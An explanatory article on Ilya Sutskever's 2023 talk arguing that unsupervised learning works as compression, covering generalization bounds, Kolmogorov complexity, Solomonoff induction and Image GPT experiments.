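# Ilya Sutskever's talks on compression and unsupervised learning

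## The 2023 talk and the problem of unsupervised learning

In August 2023, Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed a mathematical account of unsupervised learning. This kind of learning trains a model on data that isn't labelled with the right answers. He argued that such training works because it is a form of compression. A program that stores an unlabelled dataset in very few bits must exploit regularities in the data, and any that the data shares with a task will help with that task. In his account, the ideal learner is the shortest program that produces the task data when given access to the unlabelled data, and large neural networks approximate this program.

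### The occasion

Sutskever gave the talk, "An Observation on Generalization", on 14 August 2023, the first day of a week-long workshop on large language models at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley. He told the audience that he could not discuss much of OpenAI's technical work. He had recently moved his own research to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and had no results to present yet. So he returned to an idea from 2016, as The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning* reported, and warned that parts of it might seem obvious by now.

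Sutskever's talk was the only one that week to fill the room until people had to stand, according to Bob Carpenter's *Report on the large language model meeting at Berkeley*. Carpenter, a computer scientist who spoke at the same workshop, called the talk "adversarial" and put it under the heading "OpenAI is closed", because Sutskever had declined to say anything about language models and had spent the hour on probability, compression and Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that outputs a given piece of data). But the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was on leave at OpenAI at the time, recommended the talk to his blog's readers in *Palate cleanser*. One of those readers had watched the panel discussion after the talk and found it funny how little Sutskever could say when asked whether the field was running out of data or might train on synthetic text.

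### What supervised learning guarantees

Sutskever began with supervised learning, where every training example comes with its right answer: a photograph with the name of the animal in it, a recording with its transcript. Here, he said, we know why learning works, and the mathematics takes three lines. His slide gave the following bound. With probability greater than 1 − δ, every function f in the class F satisfies

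Test(f) − Train(f) ≤ √( (log |F| + log 1/δ) / |S| )

F is the set of functions the learner could produce, for instance one for every possible setting of a network's weights, and |F| is their number. S is the training set, and |S| is the number of examples in it. Train(f) is the share of those examples that f gets wrong, and Test(f) is the probability that f gets a fresh example wrong. δ is the risk of drawing an unrepresentative training set. The logarithms are natural.

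The proof starts with a single function chosen in advance. Its training error is an average over |S| independent draws, so the chance that its test error exceeds its training error by more than t is at most exp(−|S|t²). But the learner picks its function after seeing the data, so the bound must hold for all the functions at once. Adding up the individual chances shows that the chance of at least one function having a gap larger than t is at most |F| exp(−|S|t²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for t gives the formula.

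A model whose parameters fill 1,000 bits can implement at most 2^1000 functions, so log |F| is about 693. For δ = 0.01, the other term is about 4.6. With 100,000 training examples, the gap is at most √(697.8 / 100,000), or about 0.084. If the model errs on 2% of its training examples, one can be 99% confident that it errs on no more than about 10.4% of new ones. Nearly all of the 697.8 comes from the size of the function class rather than the confidence level.

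Sutskever stated the condition as low training error and more training data than degrees of freedom. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters would need more than 11 billion examples before the bound fell below 1 and began to rule anything out. Large networks often do well with far less labelled data, so the formula gives a sufficient condition for learning to succeed but leaves many actual successes unexplained. It also assumes, as Sutskever stressed, that the training and test examples come from the same distribution. A classifier trained only on daylight photographs has no guarantee for photographs taken at night.

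Textbooks often replace log |F| with the VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), the largest number of points to which the functions in a class can assign yes-or-no labels in every possible pattern. For straight lines that divide a plane, it is three. There are infinitely many such lines, so counting them gives no bound, but the VC dimension gives a finite one. Sutskever said in an aside that people invented the VC dimension only to handle infinite classes like this. Real computers store every parameter with finite precision, so the number of functions is finite and the short proof is enough.

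According to the online notes *Ilya Sutskever: An Observation on Generalization*, a listener disagreed during the questions, citing a 2007 result on learning quantum states in which the VC dimension is exponentially smaller than log |F|, and Sutskever conceded the example. The result is very probably the one in Aaronson's *The Learnability of Quantum States*. A full description of a state of n qubits, the units of quantum information, takes about 4^n numbers, which is more than a million for ten qubits. Aaronson proved that a learner can nevertheless predict the outcomes of most measurements after a number of training measurements that grows only in proportion to n. Rounding the 4^n numbers to finite precision does not fix the counting argument, because log |F| stays exponentially large. VC dimension covers only yes-or-no functions, so the proof actually uses the fat-shattering dimension,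 a counterpart for functions with real values, as *A Survey of Quantum Learning Theory* (2017) explains. The concession did little harm to the talk, because Sutskever's bound is still true for quantum states, although it gives a vastly larger amount of data than the problem needs.

### Optimizing one thing and wanting another

Unsupervised learning had no comparable guarantee, and Sutskever said that he had never seen a satisfying mathematical treatment of it. In supervised training, the algorithm reduces the error on the task the user cares about. An unsupervised algorithm reduces something else, such as the error in predicting the next word or restoring a corrupted image, while its user wants a translator or a classifier. It was not clear why reducing that error should also improve performance on the user's task.

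Researchers had hoped since the 1980s that a machine could discover the hidden structure in raw data, but for a long time the methods did not work well at small scale. By 2023, the success of large language models had made it clear that unsupervised learning works in practice, but researchers still had to explain why.

A theory of unsupervised learning has to address how the unlabelled dataset, X, relates to the data of the task, Y. It is not enough to say that the algorithm learns the structure of its input and that structure is useful, because some data has no structure. Sutskever's example was data from the uniform distribution, where every possible string is equally likely. Every unsupervised algorithm must fail on such data.

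### Distribution matching

Sutskever described one case where he thought the relation was clear enough that unsupervised learning has to work. Suppose X is a large body of English text and Y a large body of French text, with no sentences paired with their translations. The goal is to find a function f such that f(X) has the same distribution as Y. A correct translator meets this condition because it turns typical English into typical French. If the data is rich enough, very few other functions will meet it.

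A substitution cipher is a simple example of the idea. X is an English text in which someone has consistently replaced each letter with another, and Y is any other collection of ordinary English. There are 26! possible keys, about 4 × 10^26. Almost all of them turn the ciphertext into gibberish, with the wrong letter frequencies and impossible letter pairs. Given enough text, only the right key produces text distributed like English, so the codebreaker can find it without seeing any coded message paired with its solution. If the original message had been uniformly random letters, every key would fit equally well and the method would fail, as Sutskever said it must.

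He came to this idea in 2015, while at Google, and published it with five co-authors. *Towards Principled Unsupervised Learning* (Sutskever, Jozefowicz and colleagues, 2015) turns the matching condition into a quantity to minimize, the output distribution matching cost. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution of Y and the distribution of f(X), a standard measure of mismatch that equals zero only when the two coincide. A function that gets every case right brings the cost to zero, but wrong functions may do so too. How many do depends on the size of the output space. With only two labels, each correct half the time, a classifier that assigns them by coin toss matches the distribution perfectly. With whole sentences as outputs, an accidental match is very unlikely. The paper credits the basic idea to Richard Casey, who in 1986 treated machine reading of printed text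 as breaking a cipher.

The cost function was hard to minimize directly, so for several experiments the team used a substitute that they admitted was "not principled". They trained two autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce their own input, one on X and one on Y. Each had its own first and last layers, but they shared the weights in between, which the team hoped would push both toward a compatible internal representation. Passing an item from X through the first layer for X, the shared middle, and the last layer for Y then gives a candidate translation.

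This worked on simple problems. In one test, one dataset contained handwritten digits and the other contained handwritten digits whose pixels had all been shuffled in the same way. The paired network recovered the shuffle without any matched examples. It also solved ciphers on characters and on a vocabulary of 1,000 words, identifying every symbol in fewer than 10,000 training steps, although the authors noted that counting frequencies would also have solved them. When they tried English and Spanish books, the network failed to match words of similar meaning, because two real languages differ in more than their symbols.

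Another experiment came closer to an ordinary classification task. The team took the text of *The Origin of Species*, replaced each letter with a digit according to a fixed rule, and replaced each digit with a random handwritten image of it. They then trained a classifier to name the digits using only the statistics of the text. They trained a second network to distinguish runs of 20 predictions from runs of 20 true labels, and trained the classifier to make the two harder to tell apart. This alone did not produce an accurate classifier. Adding four labelled digits reduced the error on the test images to 4.7%, but with only two the error was 72%.

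The last experiment dealt with the assumption that training and test data share a distribution. Networks trained on white digits on a black background cannot recognize the same digits when the brightness is inverted. For each inverted image, the team searched for a simple transformation that would make it look like a normal digit, and about 95% of the reconstructions were correct.

Sutskever and colleagues wrote that the output space must be large and the two datasets must have very similar hidden structure. The function must also not be too flexible, because a function that can turn any distribution into any other will pass the test without having learned anything about the true correspondence. They thought the best case was a function that can make only local changes to data with long-range patterns, as a cipher does. These conditions make the 2015 claim weaker than the talk's claim that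 the method "has to work". The 2015 argument also concerns the minimum of the cost function with unlimited data, and the English–Spanish failure shows how far a trained network can be from that minimum. Sutskever told the Berkeley audience that the setup was artificial, since most unsupervised learning does not start from two datasets with a hidden translation between them.

### Prediction and compression

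For the general case, he turned to compression, starting from the well-known fact that any predictor can be used as a compressor and vice versa. Code length, the number of bits needed to store data exactly, links the two. If a model gives an outcome probability p, storing that outcome takes about log2(1/p) bits, so likelier outcomes take fewer bits.

Consider an alphabet of four symbols and a model that gives them unequal probabilities:

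| Symbol | Probability | Code | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| C | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| D | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |

The message ABAC becomes 0100110, which is 7 bits long. A model that assigns equal probability to all four symbols needs 2 bits for each, or 8 in total. If the probabilities in the table are correct, a long message encoded with them averages 1.75 bits per symbol instead of 2, and no other set of probabilities gives a lower average.

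The example works out neatly because every probability in it is a power of one half, but arithmetic coding can handle any probabilities. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and, for each symbol of the message, narrows it to a part whose share of the current interval equals the probability the model gave that symbol. A decoder that runs the same model can recover the whole message from any number in the final interval. The shortest such number takes at most about two bits more than log2(1/p), where p is the probability of the whole message.

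A compressor can also be used as a predictor, by appending each possible next symbol to the text so far and compressing each result. If the file ending in A is one bit shorter than the file ending in B, A is treated as twice as likely. Training a language model adjusts its weights to raise the probability it assigns to each next piece of text, which is the same as shortening the code for the text.

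Since the two descriptions are equivalent, Sutskever could have made his whole argument in terms of prediction, but he found compression more intuitive and said he did not know why. He had also changed his mind since 2015, when he and his co-authors wrote that density modelling (fitting probabilities to the data) had disappointed as a form of unsupervised learning because it uses no information about the task. In 2023 he argued that shortening the code for a dataset, which is density modelling, is the right approach.

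## Conditional Kolmogorov complexity as the ideal learner

Sutskever based his account of unsupervised learning on a thought experiment about two files, on what he called the most important slide of the talk. One file holds X, the unlabelled data, and the other holds Y, the data of the task. Someone joins them end to end and runs a very good compressor, C, on the result. The compressor will use patterns in X to shorten the code for Y, and vice versa, so the joint file should take no more bits than the two separate ones:

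|C(XY)| ≤ |C(X)| + |C(Y)|

Here |C(X)| is the length of the compressed file in bits. The inequality holds for good compressors but can fail for others. For example, a program that looks for repetitions only within a short stretch of text misses most of what a long X has in common with Y.

The difference between the two sides measures the structure that the compressor found in both files. Compressing two copies of the same book together saves nearly all the space the second copy would take, while compressing two files of coin tosses together saves nothing. Distribution matching is a special case. Suppose X is ordinary English and Y is other English text in a substitution cipher. A compressor that works on each file separately has to describe English spelling and grammar twice, but on the joint file it can describe them once and add the key, which takes log2(26!), or about 88 bits. Finding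 this shorter code in effect breaks the cipher, because the code includes the key.

Sutskever then considered a learning algorithm that tries to compress Y and has free access to X. He judged it by its regret, meaning how many more bits it needs than a rival algorithm with the same access. An algorithm with low regret against every rival has gotten all the help X can give in compressing Y. If X gives no help, as with uniformly random data, no rival can gain from it either.

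### The shortest program

No practical algorithm has low regret against every rival, but an idealized one does. Take a universal computer U, a machine that can run any program and has unlimited memory. The Kolmogorov complexity of X is

K(X) = min { |p| : U(p) = X }

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string X is the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes a universal computer U output X and stop. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s (Grünwald and Vitányi, *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, 2008). A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line loop prints it. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than one string in 2^k has a program more than k bits shorter than itself.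 For example, fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits.

Sutskever's theorem covers every computable compressor C and every dataset X:

K(X) ≤ |C(X)| + K(C) + O(1)

K(C) is the length of the shortest program for the compressor, and O(1) stands for a constant that depends on neither X nor C. The proof is a simulation. Write a program that consists of a short fixed instruction, the code of C, and the compressed file C(X). The instruction makes U try every possible file until it finds the one that C turns into C(X), and then output that file, which is X. The search might take longer than the age of the universe, but K counts only the length of a program and ignores its running time. Since this program outputs X, the shortest program for X can't be longer. (The formula assumes that compressed files mark their own end. Otherwise, the program must also store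 the file's length, which takes a few dozen bits.)

The shortest program therefore has a regret of at most about K(C) against any compressor C, however large the dataset is. Sutskever called it the ultimate compressor, but added that it isn't really an algorithm because K is not computable. To see why, suppose some program could compute K. A slightly longer program could then go through all strings in order, find the first whose complexity exceeds some number N, and print it. That program needs only about log2 N bits to store N, plus a fixed amount for everything else. For large N, it would be shorter than N bits, but no program that short can print a string whose complexity exceeds N. One can still find upper bounds on K(X) by running all programs side by side and noting the shortest one that has produced X so far. But a shorter one may still be running, and no general method can determine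 whether it will ever stop.

### Conditioning on a dataset

For unsupervised learning, Sutskever let the program read X free of charge:

K(Y|X) = min { |p| : U(p, X) = Y }

The same simulation gives a matching bound:

K(Y|X) ≤ |C(Y|X)| + K(C) + O(1)

C is now any compressor that can use X while compressing Y. According to the notes in *Ilya Sutskever*, the slide also read "Conditioning on a dataset, not an example". In machine learning, a conditional probability is usually the probability of one label given one input, such as the word "cat" given a photograph. Here the condition is the entire unlabelled dataset, and the program can do anything with it, including train a neural network on it.

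Yegon Kim describes such a program in the blog post *A Theory of Unsupervised Learning*. X is a large collection of unlabeled photographs, and Y is a smaller set of labeled images. The program first trains a network on X. This takes few bits because the training instructions are enough to regenerate the network's weights from X. The program also contains the weights of a small final layer that turns the network's output into predicted labels, and a code that corrects wrong predictions. Its total length is an upper bound on K(Y|X). Without X, the program would have to contain the whole network. Kim also notes that Y should mean only the labels, with their images already supplied, because the user wants to predict labels, not compress photographs.

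Suppose Y consists of 10,000 labels from ten equally likely classes. Listing them takes 10,000 × log2(10), or 33,219 bits. A compressor that reads X brings this down to 4,000 bits, and the compressor itself is a program of 8,000 bits. K(Y|X) is then at most about 12,000 bits. If the cost per label stays at 0.4 bits, the bound changes with the number of labels as follows:

| Labels | Plain list (bits) | Code under C (bits) | Program for C (bits) | Bound on K(Y\|X) (bits) |
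|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,322 | 400 | 8,000 | 8,400 |
| 10,000 | 33,219 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3,321,928 | 400,000 | 8,000 | 408,000 |

The allowance for the program is negligible with a million labels, but with 1,000 it is larger than the data. Listing 1,000 labels takes 3,322 bits and requires no learning, so a bound of 8,400 bits is useless. The bound improves on the plain list only above about 2,740 labels. This limitation matters because people mostly turn to unlabelled data when they have few labels.

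### From conditional to joint compression

Neural networks can't easily use K(Y|X) as a target. Sutskever said that one can fit a network to a big dataset, but that there was as yet no truly good way to condition on one. He claimed that ordinary compression of X and Y together would do just as well, and left out the proof as "slightly more tricky". The result he needed is the symmetry of information:

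K(X,Y) = K(X) + K(Y|X) + O(log n)

K(X,Y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs both datasets, and n is their total length. Kolmogorov and Leonid Levin obtained the theorem independently around 1967, according to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008).

K(X,Y) can't be much more than K(X) + K(Y|X), because a program that outputs X, followed by a program that reads X and outputs Y, produces both. Showing that the sum can't be much more than K(X,Y) takes a counting argument, and *Symmetry of Information* (2012) follows the same standard method. Let m be K(X,Y), and run all programs of at most m bits. Whenever one stops and outputs a pair of strings, add the pair to a list, which will have fewer than 2^(m+1) entries. Suppose X appears in about 2^k of them, each time with a different partner. Given X, one can then identify Y by its position among these partners, which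 takes about k bits. At most about 2^(m−k) strings can have that many partners, so one can identify X by its position among those strings in about m − k bits. K(Y|X) is therefore at most about k, and K(X) at most about m − k, so their sum is at most about m. The logarithmic term covers the bits needed to store m and k.

For datasets totaling a trillion bits, log2 n is about 40, so the error is a small multiple of 40 bits. The shortest joint program therefore uses K(X) bits for X and almost exactly K(Y|X) bits for Y. It makes the best possible use of X without taking X as a separate input.

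The theorem also explains the saving in the two-file experiment. For the ideal compressor, the saving is K(X) + K(Y) − K(X,Y). Up to the logarithmic term, this equals K(Y) − K(Y|X), the number of bits by which X shortens the description of Y. By symmetry, it is also the number of bits by which Y shortens the description of X.

Joint compression is close to what engineers already do. Ordinary training, known as maximum likelihood, looks for the weights θ that give the data the shortest code. To train on a second dataset, one adds its terms to the sum:

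total bits = |θ| + Σ log2(1/p_θ(x)) + Σ log2(1/p_θ(y))

The first sum runs over the items in X and the second over those in Y. |θ| is the length of the model's description, which ordinary training leaves out. Sutskever acknowledged this term and said that the equivalence holds "if you don't overfit". A network that has memorized its training data assigns that data a probability close to 1, so both sums are close to zero, but the weights now contain the information about the data.

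A network with a billion 16-bit weights takes 16 billion bits. If X takes three trillion bits under the model, the weights add only about 0.5%. If the same network had to learn from the 10,000 labels alone, its weights would take nearly half a million times as many bits as a plain list of the labels. In a joint code, the bits saved on X offset most of the model's length. A network is also less complex than its size suggests, as Kim points out. If every weight is zero, a few bits of code can replace the network, however large it is. Kim regards the usual practice of training on X and then adjusting the weights on Y as a crude approximation to joint compression.

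### Prediction and Solomonoff induction

K(Y|X) is the length of a program for labels that someone already has, whereas a learner must predict labels it hasn't seen. Solomonoff induction, proposed in 1964, connects the two by predicting with a weighted average of all predictors that a program can express. A predictor whose program has ℓ bits gets a weight of about 2^(−ℓ). The average gives any sequence at least 2^(−ℓ) times the probability that this predictor gives it, so the average's code for the sequence is at most ℓ bits longer than the predictor's. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives this proof for mixtures in general and stresses that the bound holds for every sequence, without assumptions about where the data comes from. Against the 8,000-bit program in the example, the regret is at most about 8,000 bits, the same allowance as before.

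Kim thinks this makes part of Sutskever's argument unnecessary. In a note added in December 2025, Kim argues that an observer who has X and Y should look for the shortest program whose output begins with both, and use whatever the program outputs next as the prediction. On this view, K(X,Y) is the natural target, and Sutskever took the steps in the wrong order by starting from K(Y|X) and returning to joint compression afterwards.

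*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows that the two targets can lead to different predictions. Suppose X is a long run of zeros and Y begins with a 1. If a predictor treats X and Y as one sequence, the probability it gives to that 1 keeps shrinking as X gets longer. A predictor that starts afresh on Y, with X as background data, always gives the 1 a substantial probability, because its loss has to be competitive with that of other programs scored on Y alone, including the very short one that always predicts 1. The first predictor is better for the total loss on X and Y, while the second has a guarantee for Y alone.

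In the joint version, the surprise adds only about log2 n bits for a typical run of n zeros. This fits within the error term of the symmetry theorem, so the choice between the joint and conditional versions matters only when Y is short. Sutskever also had a reason to start from K(Y|X), since his user wants good predictions on Y and doesn't care how well anything compresses X. The conditional version expresses that aim, and joint compression is a way to reach it.

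### How much the guarantee is worth

Sutskever said that K(Y|X) is the solution "definitionally". It is the length of the shortest program that produces Y from X, so its optimality follows from the definition. The theorem adds that this single target can compete with every computable compressor to within a constant. But it doesn't show that K(Y|X) is small for any real pair of datasets. Nobody can compute K(Y|X) either, whereas the supervised guarantee uses a measured training error to limit future errors.

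The guarantee also covers code length rather than task accuracy, and a classifier that gives a shorter code can make more errors. Suppose two classifiers each label 10,000 images, choosing from ten labels. The first always gives the right label a probability of 0.4 and splits the rest evenly among the other nine. The right label is always its top choice, so it makes no errors, but using it to encode the correct labels takes 13,219 bits. The second gives its top choice a probability of 0.99, also splits the rest evenly, and is right 90% of the time. It makes 1,000 errors, but encoding the correct labels with it takes about 9,940 bits.

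The two measures are loosely connected. Whenever a classifier's top choice is wrong, the right label has a probability of at most one half, so it takes at least one bit to encode. The number of errors therefore can't exceed the number of bits. A code of 4,000 bits for 10,000 labels implies at most 4,000 errors, but the ideal learner's guarantee of 12,000 bits would allow an error on every label.

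Ebtekar and colleagues take an extreme case from a 1963 argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any prediction rule, one can construct a sequence of bits that the rule always predicts wrongly. Either always predicting 0 or always predicting 1 would get at least half of those bits right. Solomonoff induction can therefore make far more mistakes than a trivial rule, even though its regret in bits is small. They add that such a sequence is unlikely to arise naturally, since constructing it requires the uncomputable predictor.

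### Dependence on the reference machine

K also depends on the universal computer U. If V is another universal computer, K measured on U exceeds K measured on V by at most the length of an interpreter, a program that lets U run V's programs. This length doesn't depend on the data, so the choice of computer matters less per bit as the dataset grows. But for a given dataset, as Sterkenburg points out, a suitable choice of computer can make the difference arbitrarily large. For example, the definition allows a computer that has the 10,000 labels built in and prints them when it reads a single 1, which makes K(Y|X) one bit.

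Predictions also depend on the machine. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) considers a sequence that starts with ten zeros. In an ordinary programming language, the program for endless zeros is shorter than the one for ten zeros followed by ones, so the prediction is that the next bit is probably 0. In a language with different basic operations, the second program is shorter, so the prediction is 1.

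Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) set out the case for Solomonoff induction in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*. Supporters answer the standard complaint that it depends on the choice of machine by pointing out that predictions from different machines converge as data accumulates. They answer the other standard complaint, that it is uncomputable, by pointing to computable approximations. Neth argues that these replies conflict, because the approximations don't always converge.

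Sterkenburg makes the stronger point that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction if one chooses the right universal machine. This is a serious problem for Sutskever's claim that large neural networks approximate the ideal compressor, because unless he specifies the machine and how close the approximation is, the same is true of every learning algorithm, including bad ones.

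Ebtekar and colleagues accept much of this. They name Simon McGregor, Daniel Herrmann, Neth and Sterkenburg as critics of the view that Solomonoff induction is a gold standard, and they agree that people can describe any preference as a preference for simplicity. They respond by measuring simplicity relative to the information one already has. Someone with no prior information must write out *Hamlet* in full or in compressed form. Someone with internet access needs only a short download command, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only its title.

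Formally, they give the universal computer a second tape, q, which holds everything the observer already has, including programming languages, software libraries and earlier data. Sutskever's X could be part of it. Let M^q be Solomonoff induction by programs that can read q, and let p be the code of a rival predictor. For any data x,

L(M^q, x) − L(p, x) ≤ I_q(p : x) + O(1)

L is the code length of x under each predictor. I_q(p : x) is the number of bits by which access to p would shorten the ideal code for x, for an observer who already has q. If M^q could also read the rival's code, it would do at least as well as the rival, up to a constant, so the rival's lead can't exceed the number of bits that code would save M^q, up to the same constant. A second theorem shows that no short program, even with random bits, can be expected to produce code with much information about x that isn't already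 in q.

This improves on the simulation bound, which includes all of K(C). In the label example, most of the compressor's 8,000 bits might be general instructions for processing images, which contain little information about these particular labels. The new bound counts only the compressor's information about the labels, so it can be useful even for 1,000 labels. A rival compressor can still do much better if someone has copied the labels into its code, but nobody could have written that code without the labels.

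The machine with the built-in labels no longer works as an objection for the same reason, since nobody could build it without having the labels first. The new bound still contains a constant that depends on U, although Ebtekar and colleagues argue that one can choose U to keep the constant small and store any other preferred language in q. They also assume that all physical processes are computable, including the work of the engineers who design rival predictors. M^q is still uncomputable, so their result doesn't resolve Sterkenburg's complaint that the theory gives no guidance on which computable approximation to use.

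## Large neural networks as approximate compressors

Nobody can run the ideal compressor, so Sutskever needed a link between it and the networks that people train. A neural network is a circuit, a fixed series of additions, multiplications and a few other simple operations, and a circuit is a small computer. The weights act as its program, since the same network with different weights computes a different function. A network with a hundred layers can run roughly a hundred steps in sequence, and its memory holds only the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error on a small batch of data. Sutskever described this as a search over the programs that such a computer can run, and called it a miracle that the search works.

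A bigger network can imitate a smaller one by setting its extra weights to zero, so its best program is at least as good as the smaller network's. Sutskever concluded that bigger networks come closer to the Kolmogorov compressor and leave less regret, and that this may be why people like them. But this argument only covers what a network can represent. SGD may fail to find the better program, and the shortest program for a dataset may need far more steps than the network has layers.

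He used the same reasoning to explain why rearranging the parts of a network seldom improves it, because the old architecture can usually simulate the new one easily. The exceptions are when the old design has a bottleneck. A recurrent neural network (RNN) processes text one piece at a time and stores what it retains in a hidden state of fixed size. The Transformer, the design behind OpenAI's GPT models, can use all the earlier text in its window. Suppose a file contains 100,000 random bits and later repeats them. An RNN whose hidden state is 1,000 16-bit numbers can carry at most 16,000 bits forward, so it needs at least 84,000 bits to encode the repeat, while a Transformer needs very few. Sutskever thought that an RNN with a very large hidden state might have become as good as a Transformer.

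### Paying for the weights

*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) describes a language model as a compressor provided that both the encoder and the decoder have the model. This is why the joint code described earlier includes the model's weights. A network with 100 billion 16-bit weights takes 1.6 trillion bits. If its training text is a trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) and the trained network encodes them at 2.5 bits each, the text takes 2.5 trillion bits and the complete file takes 4.1 trillion.

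There is a way to avoid sending the weights. The sender and the receiver start with the same training program and the same random seed, so they have identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first batch of text with the network's poor early predictions. The receiver decodes it, and both then train on that batch, which leaves them with identical networks again. The sender encodes the second batch with the improved network, and so on to the end of the data. By then the receiver has the whole text and the trained weights. This is called prequential coding, and its total cost is

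total bits = |training program| + Σ log2(1/p_t(batch t))

where p_t is the network's prediction after training on all the batches before t. If the first 1% of the tokens in the example cost 4 bits each and the rest average 2.6, the file takes about 2.6 trillion bits instead of 4.1 trillion.

The prequential code length depends on how quickly the network learns, not on how many weights it has, so a huge network can be an excellent compressor even if its weights take up more space than the data. Memorizing a batch doesn't shorten its code, because the sender encodes each batch before the network has trained on it. Sutskever's proviso "if you don't overfit" is therefore no longer necessary. In practice, the receiver has to repeat the entire training run and reproduce every prediction exactly, since decoding fails if the two sides compute different probabilities. These drawbacks don't affect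 the theory, which ignores running time.

### Image GPT

Sutskever said that the theory applies to GPT models but that they are a poor test of it, because their behaviour has a simpler explanation. A model that has learned what text tends to follow other text will continue a repeating pattern, and this can be explained without the idea of compression. He wanted evidence from another domain, so he chose an image project he had worked on at OpenAI. In *Generative Pretraining From Pixels*, Chen, Radford and colleagues (2020) trained Transformers to predict the next pixel of an image and called the system iGPT.

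They shrank each image to between 32 × 32 and 64 × 64 pixels, reduced its colours to a palette of 512, and arranged the pixels row by row in one sequence. The network used almost the same code as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and had no built-in information about which pixels were vertical neighbours. They trained the models without labels. Most of the models trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and the largest also used 100 million images from the web.

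The team then tested what the networks had learned in two ways. A linear probe keeps the network fixed and trains only a simple linear classifier on its internal activations. Fine-tuning adjusts all the weights using labelled images, so it usually scores higher but says less about what the network had learned without labels. The ImageNet accuracies were:

| Model | Weights | Image size | Linear probe | Fine-tuned |
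|---|---|---|---|---|
| iGPT-S | 76 million | 32 × 32 | 41.9% | not reported |
| iGPT-M | 455 million | 32 × 32 | 54.5% | not reported |
| iGPT-L | 1.4 billion | 32 × 32 | 60.3% | 66.3% |
| iGPT-L | 1.4 billion | 48 × 48 | 65.2% | 72.6% |
| iGPT-XL | 6.8 billion | 64 × 64 | 68.7% | not reported |

Combining activations from five layers of iGPT-XL raised its linear-probe score to 72.0%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, iGPT-L scored 96.3% with a linear probe and 99.0% with fine-tuning. The notes in *Ilya Sutskever* mistakenly attribute the fine-tuned 99% result to the model with 6 billion weights and present it alongside the linear-probe results.

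For Sutskever, the main result was that linear-probe accuracy rose as next-pixel loss fell, both during training and from smaller models to larger ones. His theory predicts this. But Chen and colleagues also found that at the same loss, larger models had better features. So two networks can give equally short codes for new images but differ in usefulness, and if the code includes the weights, the more useful network has the longer code. Prequential code length might fit the results better, because it is shorter when a network reaches a given loss sooner, but the team didn't report it.

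The experiment also tested classification with very few labels, where unlabelled data matters most. With four labels per class, a linear probe on iGPT-L classified 73.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Fine-tuning the whole network on the same 40 labels reached 42.1%, because the network memorized them. A plain list of the 40 labels takes 133 bits, while the probe's 15,360 weights take about 246,000 bits at 16 bits each. A code that stores the probe is therefore far longer than the list, so its length gives no reason to expect 73.2% accuracy.

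Sutskever called iGPT an expensive proof of concept and acknowledged that it hadn't quite matched the best unsupervised methods on ImageNet. SimCLR, which learns to recognize that two altered copies come from the same photograph, reached 76.5% with a linear probe and 375 million weights, about one eighteenth as many as iGPT-XL. SimCLR doesn't model pixels, so good unsupervised features don't require a good compressor of images.

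He attributed the gap to computing power, and later work partly supports him. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* that next-pixel prediction could reach 80% on ImageNet with about 10^24 arithmetic operations. Established methods get comparable results with 2 to 5 × 10^20, thousands of times less. Yan and colleagues expect the larger amount to become feasible within five years.

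### Linear representations

The linear probes worked better than the theory gives reason to expect. K(Y|X) allows the program to extract the labels from X in any way, however convoluted. Suppose two of a network's activations are equal when a photograph shows a cat and different otherwise. A very short program can identify the cats by comparing the two activations, but no linear classifier can, because a weighted sum can't test for equality. Sutskever said that the theory doesn't explain why networks so often arrange their information linearly, and that the reason "must be deep and profound".

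He was also puzzled that next-pixel models had better linear representations than models trained like BERT, a language model that learns to fill in hidden parts of its input. Chen and colleagues trained an iGPT-L that way, hiding each pixel with a probability of 15%. Its linear-probe accuracy was more than one percentage point lower than the next-pixel model's on CIFAR-10 and six points lower on ImageNet. Fine-tuning removed most of the difference. The BERT-style model then scored 98.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with 99.0% for the next-pixel model, and 66.5% on ImageNet, compared with 66.3%. It had apparently learned about as much useful information, but in a form that was harder for a linear classifier to use.

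When asked about this, Sutskever guessed that the difference comes from the hardest predictions. A BERT-style model can usually fill in a hidden pixel from its neighbours on both sides. A next-pixel model can use only the pixels that came before, and at the start of a new row it may have to rely on the structure of the whole image so far. By the same reasoning, diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, should also have worse linear representations.

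### The order of the data

A questioner pointed out that the order of the data matters in training a network but not in Kolmogorov complexity. The shortest programs for X followed by Y and for Y followed by X differ in length by at most a constant, because a short instruction can swap the two files. A network trained on X and then Y generally ends up with different weights from one trained in the opposite order.

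Sutskever agreed. According to the notes, he said that order matters because SGD is a weak search procedure, so features that a network learns early stay fixed for the rest of training. The ideal compressor starts its search over each time. He called the analogy "very clearly not universally applicable" but still thought it useful for explaining where unsupervised learning comes from.

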